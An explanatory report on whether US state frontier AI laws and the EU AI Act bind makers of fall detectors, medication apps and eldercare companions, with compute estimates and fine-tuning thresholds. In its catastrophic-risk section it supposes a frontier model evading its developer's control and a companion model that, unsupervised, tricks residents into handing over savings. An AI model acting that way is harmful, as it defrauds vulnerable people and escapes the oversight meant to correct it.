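# Whether frontier AI rules reach eldercare, fall-detection and medication apps

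## Models, apps and the companies between them

Frontier AI rules are laws that place duties on the companies training the most capable AI models. They seldom directly bind the makers of fall detectors, medication reminders or eldercare services, but they indirectly affect those products that run on a model whose developer has to comply. Whether a product is safe to sell is mostly a matter for medical-device law, consumer and product-safety law and, in the European Union, the parts of the AI Act that deal with products.

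A frontier model is one at or near the limit of current capability, and lawmakers usually identify such models by the amount of computation used to train them. Companies that make care technology rarely train anything on that scale. Many use small models of their own, and others rent or adapt a large model that somebody else trained. Whether frontier rules reach a given app therefore depends first on which model it uses and who trained that model.

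### From the model developer to the resident

The chain begins with a model developer, which trains a large model on text, images or other data. Under the EU AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, a model is a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model if it can do many tasks and other firms can build it into many products. The developer may publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, for others to download, or it may keep them private and offer access through an API, which lets another company's software send requests to the developer's servers and receive answers.

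The downstream provider, or app maker, then builds the model into a product and sells it under its own name. The app maker writes the instructions that steer the model, connects it to sensors or medicine lists, and decides who gets an alert. The European Commission explains in its guidance that the Act requires GPAI developers to give these companies documents setting out what the model can and cannot do.

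A deployer, in eldercare typically a care home or home-care agency, then uses the finished system in its work. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), model developers generally have more expertise and money, while app makers and deployers know far more about the setting. The older person or the carer is the last in the chain and wears the band, reads the answer or receives the alarm. The term "deployer" covers use at work, so a daughter who installs an app for her father is not one, and in private homes the chain often has no deployer.

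In 2025, Sage, an American company that sells software to senior living communities, launched Sage Detect, a camera system that alerts staff to falls. *Meet Sage Detect, the AI-Powered Future of Senior Care* (2025), the company's announcement, credits the system's accuracy to vision-language models, which take images as input and produce text. An outside developer supplies the model, Sage makes the app, and Agemark, the senior living operator that first piloted the system, is the deployer.

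Other supply chains are shorter because the company trains its own small classifier and has no model supplier. Google both trains the Gemini family of large models and sells the Pixel Watch, which detects falls, but making Gemini does not make the watch's fall detector a frontier model.

### Model, system and product

A model only turns an input into an output. An AI system is built around a model to make it usable. The AI Act's definition, which Gardhouse and colleagues reproduce, covers a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The product is what the buyer pays for, which for a wristband includes the strap, the battery, the link to an alarm centre and the leaflet in the box.

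The difference between a model and the app built on it can decide whether a fall goes unnoticed. Junca and Junca (2026), in *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell*, tested a prototype home monitor from their company, Senecta. A thermal camera and a microphone run all the time. When sound and movement coincide, the software cuts a short clip, renders it as a colour video and sends it to Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash model to ask whether someone fell. If the answer is yes, the device asks the person aloud whether they are okay. Apart from Google's model, Senecta made the whole system, including the three-sentence instruction sent to the model.

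One of those sentences told the model that a person who goes out of view has not fallen. In laboratory tests on two people whom the developers had kept out of their prompt development, the system caught 69% of staged falls with that sentence and 83% without it. In an occupied room, removing the sentence raised the number of visible staged falls it caught from four of nine to all nine, though it then also mistook two deliberate lie-downs for falls. Nine falls in one room is a tiny sample, but the laboratory result points the same way. Google could not have found the problem by testing Gemini alone. Gardhouse and colleagues argue more generally that a model's developer can't fully anticipate risks that arise only once someone has built the model into a particular system.

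A newer model did not help either. Given the same request, Gemini 3.8 Flash caught 67% of the laboratory falls, while the older 3.7 Flash caught 77%. An app maker that switches to its supplier's newest model may therefore be selling a worse fall detector.

### Three test products

Three invented products stand in for the range of things on sale. They differ mainly in where the model comes from.

| Test product | What it does | Model inside |
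|---|---|---|
| Fall detector | A wristband or room sensor that raises an alarm after a fall | A small classifier that the maker trained itself |
| Medication app | Reminds people to take medicines and answers questions about drug interactions | A large model that belongs to another company, reached over an API |
| Eldercare companion | Talks with a resident, watches for changes and alerts family | A large model that the maker has fine-tuned |

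The fall detector is the most common design, and most such devices contain no general-purpose model. *Google Pixel Watch can now detect when you fall*, by Google product managers Unadkat and Shi (2023), describes motion sensors and machine learning that runs on the watch itself. Paul, a ceiling-mounted room sensor in Arizona assisted-living homes, uses radar and has no camera or audio recorder, according to Axios' *How AI helps prevent falls at Arizona senior living facilities* (2026).

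Research prototypes show how small these models can be. *Efficient Fall Detection from Wrist-Worn IMU Signals via Knowledge Distillation* (Taheri, Salehi and Kim, 2026) describes a wrist detector with about 12,300 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It classifies 15 seconds of motion readings as a fall or no fall. Training it to imitate a larger model that also received readings from the waist, chest and ankle raised its accuracy from 90.2% to 95.1%. All the volunteers were under 55, so its accuracy for an 85-year-old is unknown. *MicroNAS* (Mohasel, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for people with a prosthetic leg, designed to fit on a chip with 320 kilobytes of memory.

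Models that track a person's skeleton on video are bigger than the wrist detector. Those that *DistillH-Mamba* (2026) compares have between 23 and 108 million parameters. That is still well below the European Commission's rough yardstick for a GPAI model, which corresponds to about a billion parameters trained on large datasets, some 80,000 times the size of the wrist detector. A GPAI model must also be able to generate language, images or video, which a classifier with two possible answers cannot do.

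*The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia* (Khanna, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reviews 13 studies of fall technology for people with dementia. The methods ranged from decision trees and small neural networks to commercial radar, and none of the studies reported using a language model. One floor-sensor prototype sounds a buzzer when seven or more pressure sensors are active at once. This prototype is arguably not an AI system, since a person wrote the rule and the device infers nothing. The review's search ended in July 2025, though, and a few fall detectors now rely on large models.

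Sage Detect is a fall-detection product that is already on sale. In *Adam Zhao on Revolutionizing Fall Detection with AI* (2025), an interview on the company's website, its head of AI says that it uses the largest vision-language model on the market, but he doesn't name the model. If that is accurate, it is the kind of model that frontier rules cover. Zhao explains the product's timing by saying that commercial models had become cheap enough to use at scale. The Senecta figures support this. Its prototype sent about five clips an hour during ordinary living, at just under a cent each, or a little over a dollar a day for one room.

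It isn't yet clear that the large models do the job better. Junca and Junca compared Gemini with two conventional detectors built on the laboratory recordings. The detectors caught 94% and 100% of the laboratory falls by the same two people, far more than Gemini did. In the occupied room they raised 24 and 14 false alarms a day, while Gemini raised none in 76 hours but missed five of the nine visible falls. For care robots, *Vision–Language Model for Fall Detection in Socially Assistive Robotics* (2026) reports high detection rates with a few false alarms for an off-the-shelf vision-language model, and 97.5% to 100% accuracy for skeleton-based methods. A home that would switch off a detector over frequent false alarms may still prefer a large model, and such use, now the exception, could become common if prices keep falling.

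Medication apps normally use a large model for conversational features. RxAgent, a small project for elderly patients and their carers, offers reminders, drug interaction alerts and a mode for managing several family members' medicines. Its stated model is Google's Gemini 2.5. According to a directory listing, DoseMed has similar functions, an assistant that runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and information from more than 10,000 US drug labels.

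Suppose a user of the test app asks whether ibuprofen is safe with a blood thinner. The app adds its own instructions to the question, perhaps along with the user's medicine list and the text of the relevant labels, and sends everything to the model developer's servers. The developer's model writes an answer and the app displays it. The app maker never has a copy of the model, so the app depends on those servers for its answers. During Senecta's tests, the wait for an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from about 9 seconds to between 50 and 170, and some requests got no answer. The reminders need only a clock and a list, so they would keep working if the supplier cut off access.

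An app maker can also avoid the biggest models. Elangovan, Ong and colleagues did this in Singapore with a chatbot for medication enquiries (*Development and evaluation of a lightweight large language model chatbot*, 2025).

The maker of the eldercare companion starts with a large model and fine-tunes it, training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset. In *From zero-target transfer to target-site personalization*, Ryu and Jung (2026) fine-tuned three vision-language models, Qwen, LLaVA and InternVL, to improve their fall detection. They left the original weights unchanged and trained a small set of additional ones, a common technique called low-rank adaptation that takes relatively little computation. On footage from places not in the training data, Qwen's score for ranking falls above non-falls rose from 0.821 to 0.912, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. InternVL, which started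 at 0.939, gained much less.

A companion maker would do the same with conversations instead of video. Whether the law then treats the company as a model developer depends mainly on how much computation the extra training takes, which is usually a small amount.

Existing systems each do part of the companion's job. *Redefining Elderly Care with Agentic AI*, a 2025 review, cites CaLM, a caregiving language model meant to support tools for carers, and ElderQA-GPT, which answers questions about diseases of old age. Sage Detect does the monitoring, tracking sleep, activity and bathroom visits so that staff can notice a decline early. A product that combined these functions would hold intimate conversations with a resident and also decide when the family should worry, and it could use the same fine-tuned model for both.

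### Two ways to regulate

Lawmakers have started from opposite ends of this chain. One approach regulates a model for what it could do, regardless of who uses it. The AI Act takes this approach in its top tier, GPAI models with systemic risk, which covers models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under the voluntary code of practice for these models, every developer must assess four risks, which Gardhouse and colleagues summarise as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other risks, but only those that stem from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely through products built on the model. A missed fall or a wrong answer about one patient's tablets does not fit these criteria well.

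The other approach regulates a product according to what its maker sells it to do, which lawyers call its intended purpose. Medical-device law works this way, and so does much of the AI Act's high-risk category. Two apps built on the same model can therefore have quite different legal positions if one maker advertises general conversation and the other advertises drug-interaction checks. The size of the model matters little. A wristband running a 12,300-parameter model poses no systemic risk, but its wearer can be harmed if it misses a fall. In a study of people over 90 that Junca and Junca cite, about 80% of those who fell were at least once unable to get up without help, and three in ten of that group lay on the floor for an hour or more.

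## Whom the frontier laws bind

California, New York and Illinois each have a frontier AI law, and the European counterpart is Chapter V of the EU AI Act (Articles 51 to 56). None of these laws binds the maker of the fall detector or the medication app. The companion's maker has done some training of its own, but it is very probably outside them too.

### The three state laws

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the original text and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes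 Illinois as the third state to put safety and reporting duties on large AI developers.

According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois modelled its act on the other two, and the key definitions are practically identical. A frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks. A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

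Revenue matters only for a company that has already crossed the computation threshold. A pharmacy chain that takes in $100 billion a year and puts a rented model into its medication app is not a large frontier developer, because it is not a frontier developer. The California legislature intended this, and wrote in its findings about not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law). Legislators also noted that such companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future, and from January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

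All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, with details such as its languages, intended uses and restrictions. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state and may not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework that covers how they test for catastrophic risk, how the results affect release decisions, and how they prevent theft of unreleased weights. From 2028, Illinois will require these large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, and to publish the audit report with redactions.

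New York and Illinois add a registration duty. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. Only large frontier developers have to file, so the natural reading is that nobody else can break this rule. The same section might still worry an app maker, because it sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" in New York without a filing, and the Act never defines a large frontier model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has nearly the same wording.

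In all three states, only the attorney general can seek the main civil penalties, and only from large frontier developers. These laws give no claim to an older person hurt by a medication app, but each leaves her rights under other laws unchanged.

### Chapter V of the EU AI Act

The EU has two thresholds, both lower than the American one, and no revenue test. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* give an indicative criterion that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the high-impact capabilities that put it in the systemic-risk tier. That is a tenth of the American figure, so a model can be in Europe's top tier without being a frontier model in California.

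Every GPAI provider must keep technical documentation, supply information to companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Article 55 also requires providers in the systemic-risk tier to evaluate their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These providers must also notify the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI models.

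The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. Article 101 caps a fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, much more than under the American laws.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, Chapter V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
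| Training computation | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | About 10^23 for GPAI; above 10^25 for systemic risk |
| Revenue threshold for the heavier duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year | Notification of systemic-risk models |
| Compulsory yearly audit | No | No | From 2028 | No |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
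| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit in 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

### The three products against the thresholds

The fall detector's training computation is easy to estimate. A common rule of thumb allows about six operations per parameter for each training example, two to produce an output and four to work out how to correct it. For a classifier with a million parameters and a billion training examples, that gives:

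6 × 10^6 parameters × 10^9 examples = 6 × 10^15 FLOP

The result is about 17 million times smaller than the EU's indicative threshold of 10^23 and 17 billion times smaller than the states' threshold of 10^26. A billion examples is also a generous assumption, because at 15 seconds of wrist readings each, they would last about 475 years end to end, though training in practice reuses the same recordings many times.

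The rule can undercount because some networks reuse each parameter for every reading in a recording. At 50 readings a second for 15 seconds, such a network uses each parameter 750 times per example, which brings the total to 4.5 × 10^18 FLOP. The detector is still about 22,000 times below the lower European threshold.

The medication app may well run on a frontier model, but its maker did not train that model. In the state laws, unlike in the AI Act, deploying a frontier model means making it available to a third party for use or for combination with other software. The model supplier does this, and an app maker that passes the model's answers on to its customers arguably does too. Even so, the duties that come with deployment don't bind the app maker, because they apply only to frontier developers.

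New York's law covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in the state, which could include the model inside an app on a phone in Brooklyn. Even then, the duties fall on the company that trained the model. In the EU, Chapter V applies to providers of models, whereas the medication app's maker is a downstream provider.

The companion's maker has fine-tuned a model, and fine-tuning counts towards the 10^26-operation threshold in the state definitions. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose AI model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification is significant. Training a companion on some conversations would very rarely meet that test.

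### Large models with narrow uses

Suppose a company used 10^24 FLOP to train a model on a huge archive of care-home video, and the model could output only "fall" or "no fall". It would not be a GPAI model, even though its training compute is ten times the EU's indicative figure, because Article 3(63) of the Act requires significant generality and the ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. The state laws would exclude it even at 10^27 operations, because it isn't a foundation model.

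ESM3, a family of protein-design models from EvolutionaryScale, is a harder case because it does many things within one field. It can predict a protein's structure, work out its function and design proteins that don't exist in nature, and other software can build on its output. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the Act's criteria. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, gives one billion parameters as a yardstick for general-purpose models. Even the smallest ESM3 model, with 1.4 billion, exceeds it.

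The paper puts ESM3's training at 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, about ten times the EU indicator. It attributes this figure to the smallest version, which looks like a mistake. That version has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 771 billion tokens (the units of training data). At six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, below the indicator. The paper's figure fits the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, far better. So the smallest ESM3 probably doesn't meet the computation test, though the largest easily does.

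Both are outside the Commission's definition anyway, because they don't generate language. ESM3 takes in and produces descriptions of proteins. According to the Commission's guidelines, models use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. The guidelines also exclude models that only play chess or simulate physical systems, and models that generate song lyrics but can do little else.

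Qureshi and colleagues consider this a gap in the law. By their assessment, which they admit is subjective, ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier. They note that the Act lists biological sequences among the things the Commission should consider when it designates systemic-risk models. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, but only if it is a GPAI model. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what "generality" means. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that, for now, the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3.

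If the Court did accept generality within a single field, the rules might affect some care technology. A very large model of wearable-sensor data that detected falls, tracked sleep, spotted irregular heart rhythms and measured frailty would, like ESM3, be general within its field, but a model that only detects falls would not.

### Could a faulty medication update be a catastrophic risk?

Suppose the medication app's maker releases an update, and for the next week the app tells people on blood thinners that ibuprofen is safe. Sixty of them are hospitalized with serious bleeding.

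The state laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's activities will materially contribute to death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must also arise from "a single incident". If one update led to sixty serious injuries in sixty kitchens over seven days, there would be enough injuries to meet the threshold, but whether they arose from a single incident would be debatable. The defence would argue that each injury was a separate incident, while the attorney general would argue that the update made them all one incident. The statutes don't define "incident", and both readings are reasonable.

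The claim fails because of what the model did. In that single incident, the frontier model must be doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or that would, if a human did it, be murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

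Bad drug advice has nothing to do with weapons or with escaping control. The listed crimes are the nearest match, but not a close one. A pharmacist who carelessly gave the same advice could face a negligence claim, or perhaps a manslaughter charge if somebody died, but neither is on the list. Murder and assault are, but they require a guilty state of mind, which an honest mistake lacks. The update would therefore fall outside the definition even if it injured 6,000 people.

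One exclusion covers harm from a frontier model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. If a bug in the app had deleted blood thinners from the medicine list before sending it to the model, the model's answer might have been sensible given that list. Another exclusion is for information that people can find elsewhere in much the same form. It would cover a correct summary of a drug label, but probably not an answer that contradicts every label.

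An eldercare product could meet the definition in more extreme circumstances, for example if a frontier model inside the companion, with nobody supervising, tricked residents into transferring their savings. Theft by false pretences is expressly listed. But for the losses to exceed $1 billion, more than 50,000 residents would have to lose $20,000 each, and a court would have to treat all the thefts as one incident.

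The duty to report critical safety incidents can apply to much smaller events. These incidents include any death or bodily injury that results from loss of control of a frontier model, or from someone accessing or changing its weights without authorisation. If an intruder changed the weights of the supplier's model and one user of the medication app was injured by a dangerous dose as a result, the frontier developer would have to report it, but the app maker would not.

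The AI Act's definition of systemic risk sets no minimum number of victims. Its reference to reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health and safety could, on its own, cover sixty people with serious bleeding. But the risk must also be specific to the high-impact capabilities of GPAI models. Getting ibuprofen wrong does not depend on advanced capabilities, and a weaker model is more likely to do it. The case for systemic risk is somewhat better if the fault lies in the supplier's model and spreads to hundreds of apps at once, because the definition refers to harm that can spread at scale. Even then, the link to advanced capabilities would still have to be proved.

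Under the Act, even one death or one case of serious harm to a person's health counts as a serious incident. The supplier of a systemic-risk model might therefore have to report the bleeding cases under Article 55, even if they don't amount to a systemic risk.

### When a frontier developer sells the health app

If Google launched the medication app itself, using a Gemini model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the state laws would already bind Google as a frontier developer. Google would have to publish a transparency report if the app introduced a new frontier model, because offering the model to consumers is probably a form of deployment. Using a model already on the market would add no new obligations. Google's frontier AI framework would have to address catastrophic risk but could leave out drug interactions.

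It would make little difference if a subsidiary sold the app. Under the state laws, affiliates' revenue counts toward whether a frontier developer is large, but a subsidiary that trains no frontier model doesn't become a frontier developer itself. If a drug company with revenue of $30 billion owned a young firm that had trained a frontier model, though, that firm would be a large frontier developer however little it earned itself.

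In the EU, common ownership can change who supervises the app. National authorities normally supervise AI systems, but Article 75 of the AI Act gives some of that work to the AI Office. Under the original text, the AI Office supervised a system built on a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model if the same provider had developed both. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026, extended this to GPAI-based systems developed within the same undertaking as the model's provider, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #34* (2026). In EU competition law, an undertaking can be a whole group of companies. If the term means the same here, a frontier developer can't avoid the AI Office's supervision by having a subsidiary develop the app.

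The AI Office's new powers also cover companies in the same group that deploy those systems, and AI systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines.

The exception for regulated products could matter most for health apps. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 excluded from the AI Office's supervision AI systems related to products under the safety laws in the Act's Annex I, which include the laws on medical devices. If the final Article 75 keeps that exclusion, national authorities would supervise a frontier developer's medication app that counts as a medical device, while the AI Office would supervise the same developer's general wellness chatbot. The Omnibus took machinery out of the direct scope of the Act's high-risk rules, but Freshfields reports that medical devices remain fully covered. The exclusion would therefore change who supervises the app without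 changing the developer's duties.

Supervision by the AI Office doesn't turn an app into a GPAI model. The Office would enforce the same rules for AI systems that a national authority would, such as the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI. If an independent company makes the medication app, the national authority normally stays in charge, though that could change if the model supplier bought the company. This part of Article 75 covers only systems based on a GPAI model, so it doesn't affect the Pixel Watch's fall detector.

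### Federal preemption

Congress can override state AI laws, a power known as preemption, but had not done so as of early December 2026. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. In December 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14365 directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and it withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and SB 53 remains in force.

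The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), whose sponsors include Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The House received it on 23 July 2026 and referred it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Section 9 would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for independent auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Trahan's office gives SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of the laws Section 9 targets (*Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

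The bill would leave most state health and consumer rules in force. It preserves state laws that apply generally and don't target AI developers. States could still regulate the companies and people who use AI systems, including through consumer-protection, contract and privacy law, as long as they don't impose duties on developers about how to build, test or release a model. For example, a state rule on how care homes must respond to a fall alarm would still apply.

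It's less clear what would happen to a state law that required makers of AI fall detectors to report missed falls. Section 9 refers to "artificial intelligence developers" without limiting the phrase to frontier developers, and its incident-reporting part covers safety incidents involving "an AI model". This wording could cover a company that trains its own small classifier. The surrounding text is about catastrophic harm, so a court would probably read the section more narrowly. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises a similar doubt about whether state privacy and civil rights laws would be safe if courts read "developer" broadly.

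Another part of the bill could affect the companion more directly than any of the state laws. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the suspension would also cover models fine-tuned from it unless the order exempted them. The companion's maker might then have to replace its model at very short notice, even if the companion had caused no harm.

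The bill is likely to change before it advances. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would turn Section 9 into "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal one but keep stricter ones. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections and that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte. Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress begins in January, so someone will have to reintroduce this one.

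The executive branch's attempts are broader and threaten state consumer rules more. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement, under which federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. Colorado had replaced that act in May, before any court ruled on the lawsuits against it, and the FTC's theory remains untested. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement would not bind a court, though it might discourage states from passing new rules.

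Small app makers have their own reasons to want uniform rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel on 1 December at which the industry representative Matt Schruers argued that inconsistent state requirements are especially costly for smaller businesses. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, wanted the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and the states to keep control of matters such as fraud and children's safety online. The FRONTIER Act is closer to Fiefia's proposal. It would spare frontier developers some conflicting state duties, but a company selling a medication app in all 50 states would still have to follow each state's consumer and privacy laws.

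## When fine-tuning makes an app company a model developer

Fine-tuning almost certainly does not make the eldercare companion's maker a model developer under EU law. The maker would have to do between 80 and 8,000 times more training to become one, depending on which threshold applies. American state law is less clear, because the frontier statutes add later fine-tuning to the original training run without specifying which company the combined total is attributed to.

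### The one-third test

The AI Act deals with fine-tuning of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models only in its recitals, which don't specify how much fine-tuning creates a new model. The European Commission proposed an answer in its July 2025 *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's GPAI model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

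App makers often don't know the original figure. The Commission expects them to estimate it if they can, and otherwise to use a fallback:

- a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, if the original is a GPAI model with systemic risk;
- a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22, for any other GPAI model.

An app maker that meets the test with an ordinary GPAI model takes on the basic provider duties, but only for its own changes. It must document the modification, and its copyright policy and public summary of training content only need to cover the data it added. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there. The public summary might be the most awkward of these duties for the maker of a companion app tuned on residents' conversations.

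The consequences are much heavier if the original is a systemic-risk model. The Commission then presumes that the modified model is one too, so the app maker must notify the Commission within two weeks and take on all the Article 55 duties. In the April 2025 draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (European Commission, 2025), the AI Office wrote that the modifier would have to assess systemic risk again for the whole modified model. The final text omits that sentence, but it is hard to see how anyone could assess the risk of a modification separately from the model.

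It can also be unclear who modified the model. Many suppliers offer fine-tuning over an API, where the app maker uploads its examples and the supplier runs the training and keeps the weights. The Commission would decide such cases individually, and considers control of the weights an important factor. If the supplier counts as the modifier, the tuned version is part of its existing model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that the one-third test applies only to downstream companies, and that an original provider's later fine-tuning never creates a new model.

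### The companion in numbers

Suppose the companion's maker downloads a model with 70 billion parameters and fine-tunes it on one billion tokens of conversation. That is a lot of talk, about nine and a half years of it without a pause at 150 words a minute. The Commission's annex uses the same rule of thumb as the fall-detector estimate, six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (7 × 10^10 parameters) × 10^9 tokens = 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP

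The annex also gives a formula based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips, the running time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. With the annex's figures for an Nvidia H100 chip (a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, half of it achieved), a server with eight chips would finish the job in about 30 hours.

| Amount of training | FLOP | Compared with the companion | Time on the same server |
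|---|---|---|---|
| The companion's fine-tuning | 4.2 × 10^20 | 1 | 30 hours |
| Fallback for an ordinary GPAI model | 3.3 × 10^22 | 80 times more | 14 weeks |
| A third of the original, if it was trained on 15 trillion tokens | 2.1 × 10^24 | 5,000 times more | 17 years |
| Fallback for a systemic-risk model | 3.3 × 10^24 | 8,000 times more | 27 years |

The third row applies if the developer has published the number of training tokens. When a company retrains all of a model's weights, the parameter count is the same for the original training and the retraining, so the test depends only on the number of tokens. The companion's maker would need to use five trillion tokens to count as a model developer. It has good reason to look up the published number, because the fallback for an ordinary model is about 60 times stricter than the real threshold in this example.

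Some choices change the total, though not by enough to matter. Training on the same data three times triples the computation, while low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged, cuts it by roughly a third. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the count probably also includes the computation used to generate private synthetic data, even data that is later discarded. Generating ten billion tokens of synthetic conversation with a 70-billion-parameter model and keeping the best billion would add 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, more than three times the computation of the training itself. The total would still be about 1,800 times below the fallback.

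Repeated tuning is a more serious uncertainty. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines do not address whether successive modifications add up, and advises companies to keep a running total. If they do add up, a maker that retuned the companion every month would take more than six years to reach even the lower fallback. The April draft set a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^21 FLOP for ordinary models, which the same maker would have passed in its eighth month.

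### Prompts, documents and distilled models

Most app makers never fine-tune a model. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg rank the ways of customising a model from lightest to heaviest. The lightest are writing prompts, changing settings such as the randomness of the answers, and retrieval, in which the app looks up relevant documents and adds them to the question. None of these changes the weights or uses any training computation. The medication app uses retrieval when it sends drug labels along with a question about ibuprofen, so its maker has no training computation to count under the one-third test.

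Distillation is one of the heavier ways to adapt a model, but it may not modify the original model either. A company trains a new, smaller model to imitate the answers of a larger one, which stays unchanged. The legal question is whether the small model is itself a GPAI model. Suppose the companion's maker trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch on 100 billion tokens of a larger model's answers. That takes 6 × 10^20 FLOP, about 170 times below the 10^23 indicator, and the Commission does not count the computation that went into the larger model. Hacker and Holweg argue that a distilled model which inherits the abilities of a model above the threshold should still count as general-purpose unless there is evidence to the contrary. The guidelines partly allow for this, because a model below the indicator can qualify in exceptional cases if it really is general.

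An app maker can also become a model provider without training anything. Some developers exclude the EU when they release a model. If the exclusion is clear and an app maker builds the model into a product for the EU market anyway, the Commission treats the app maker as the model's provider. The app maker's duties would cover the whole model, including training data it has never seen. For a small company that downloads its models, this is probably a more realistic risk than the one-third test, and the company can avoid it by reading the licence.

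Whether branding makes a company a model provider is more disputed. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that puts its own name on a GPAI model should count as the provider, by analogy with the Act's rule on rebranding high-risk systems. Their example is a firm called Prompt Company offering "PromptCompany-GPT". Orrick also sees a risk for companies that market a modified model under their own name. But the Commission's test has no criterion about names, and CMS's *General-purpose AI models* concludes that a company selling a chatbot under its own brand after modest fine-tuning is the provider of an AI system only. The companion's maker can therefore put its name on the companion, but would be wise not to advertise a model of its own.

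### Who inherits the total under American law?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations and has no one-third test. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification that "the developer applies" to an earlier model.

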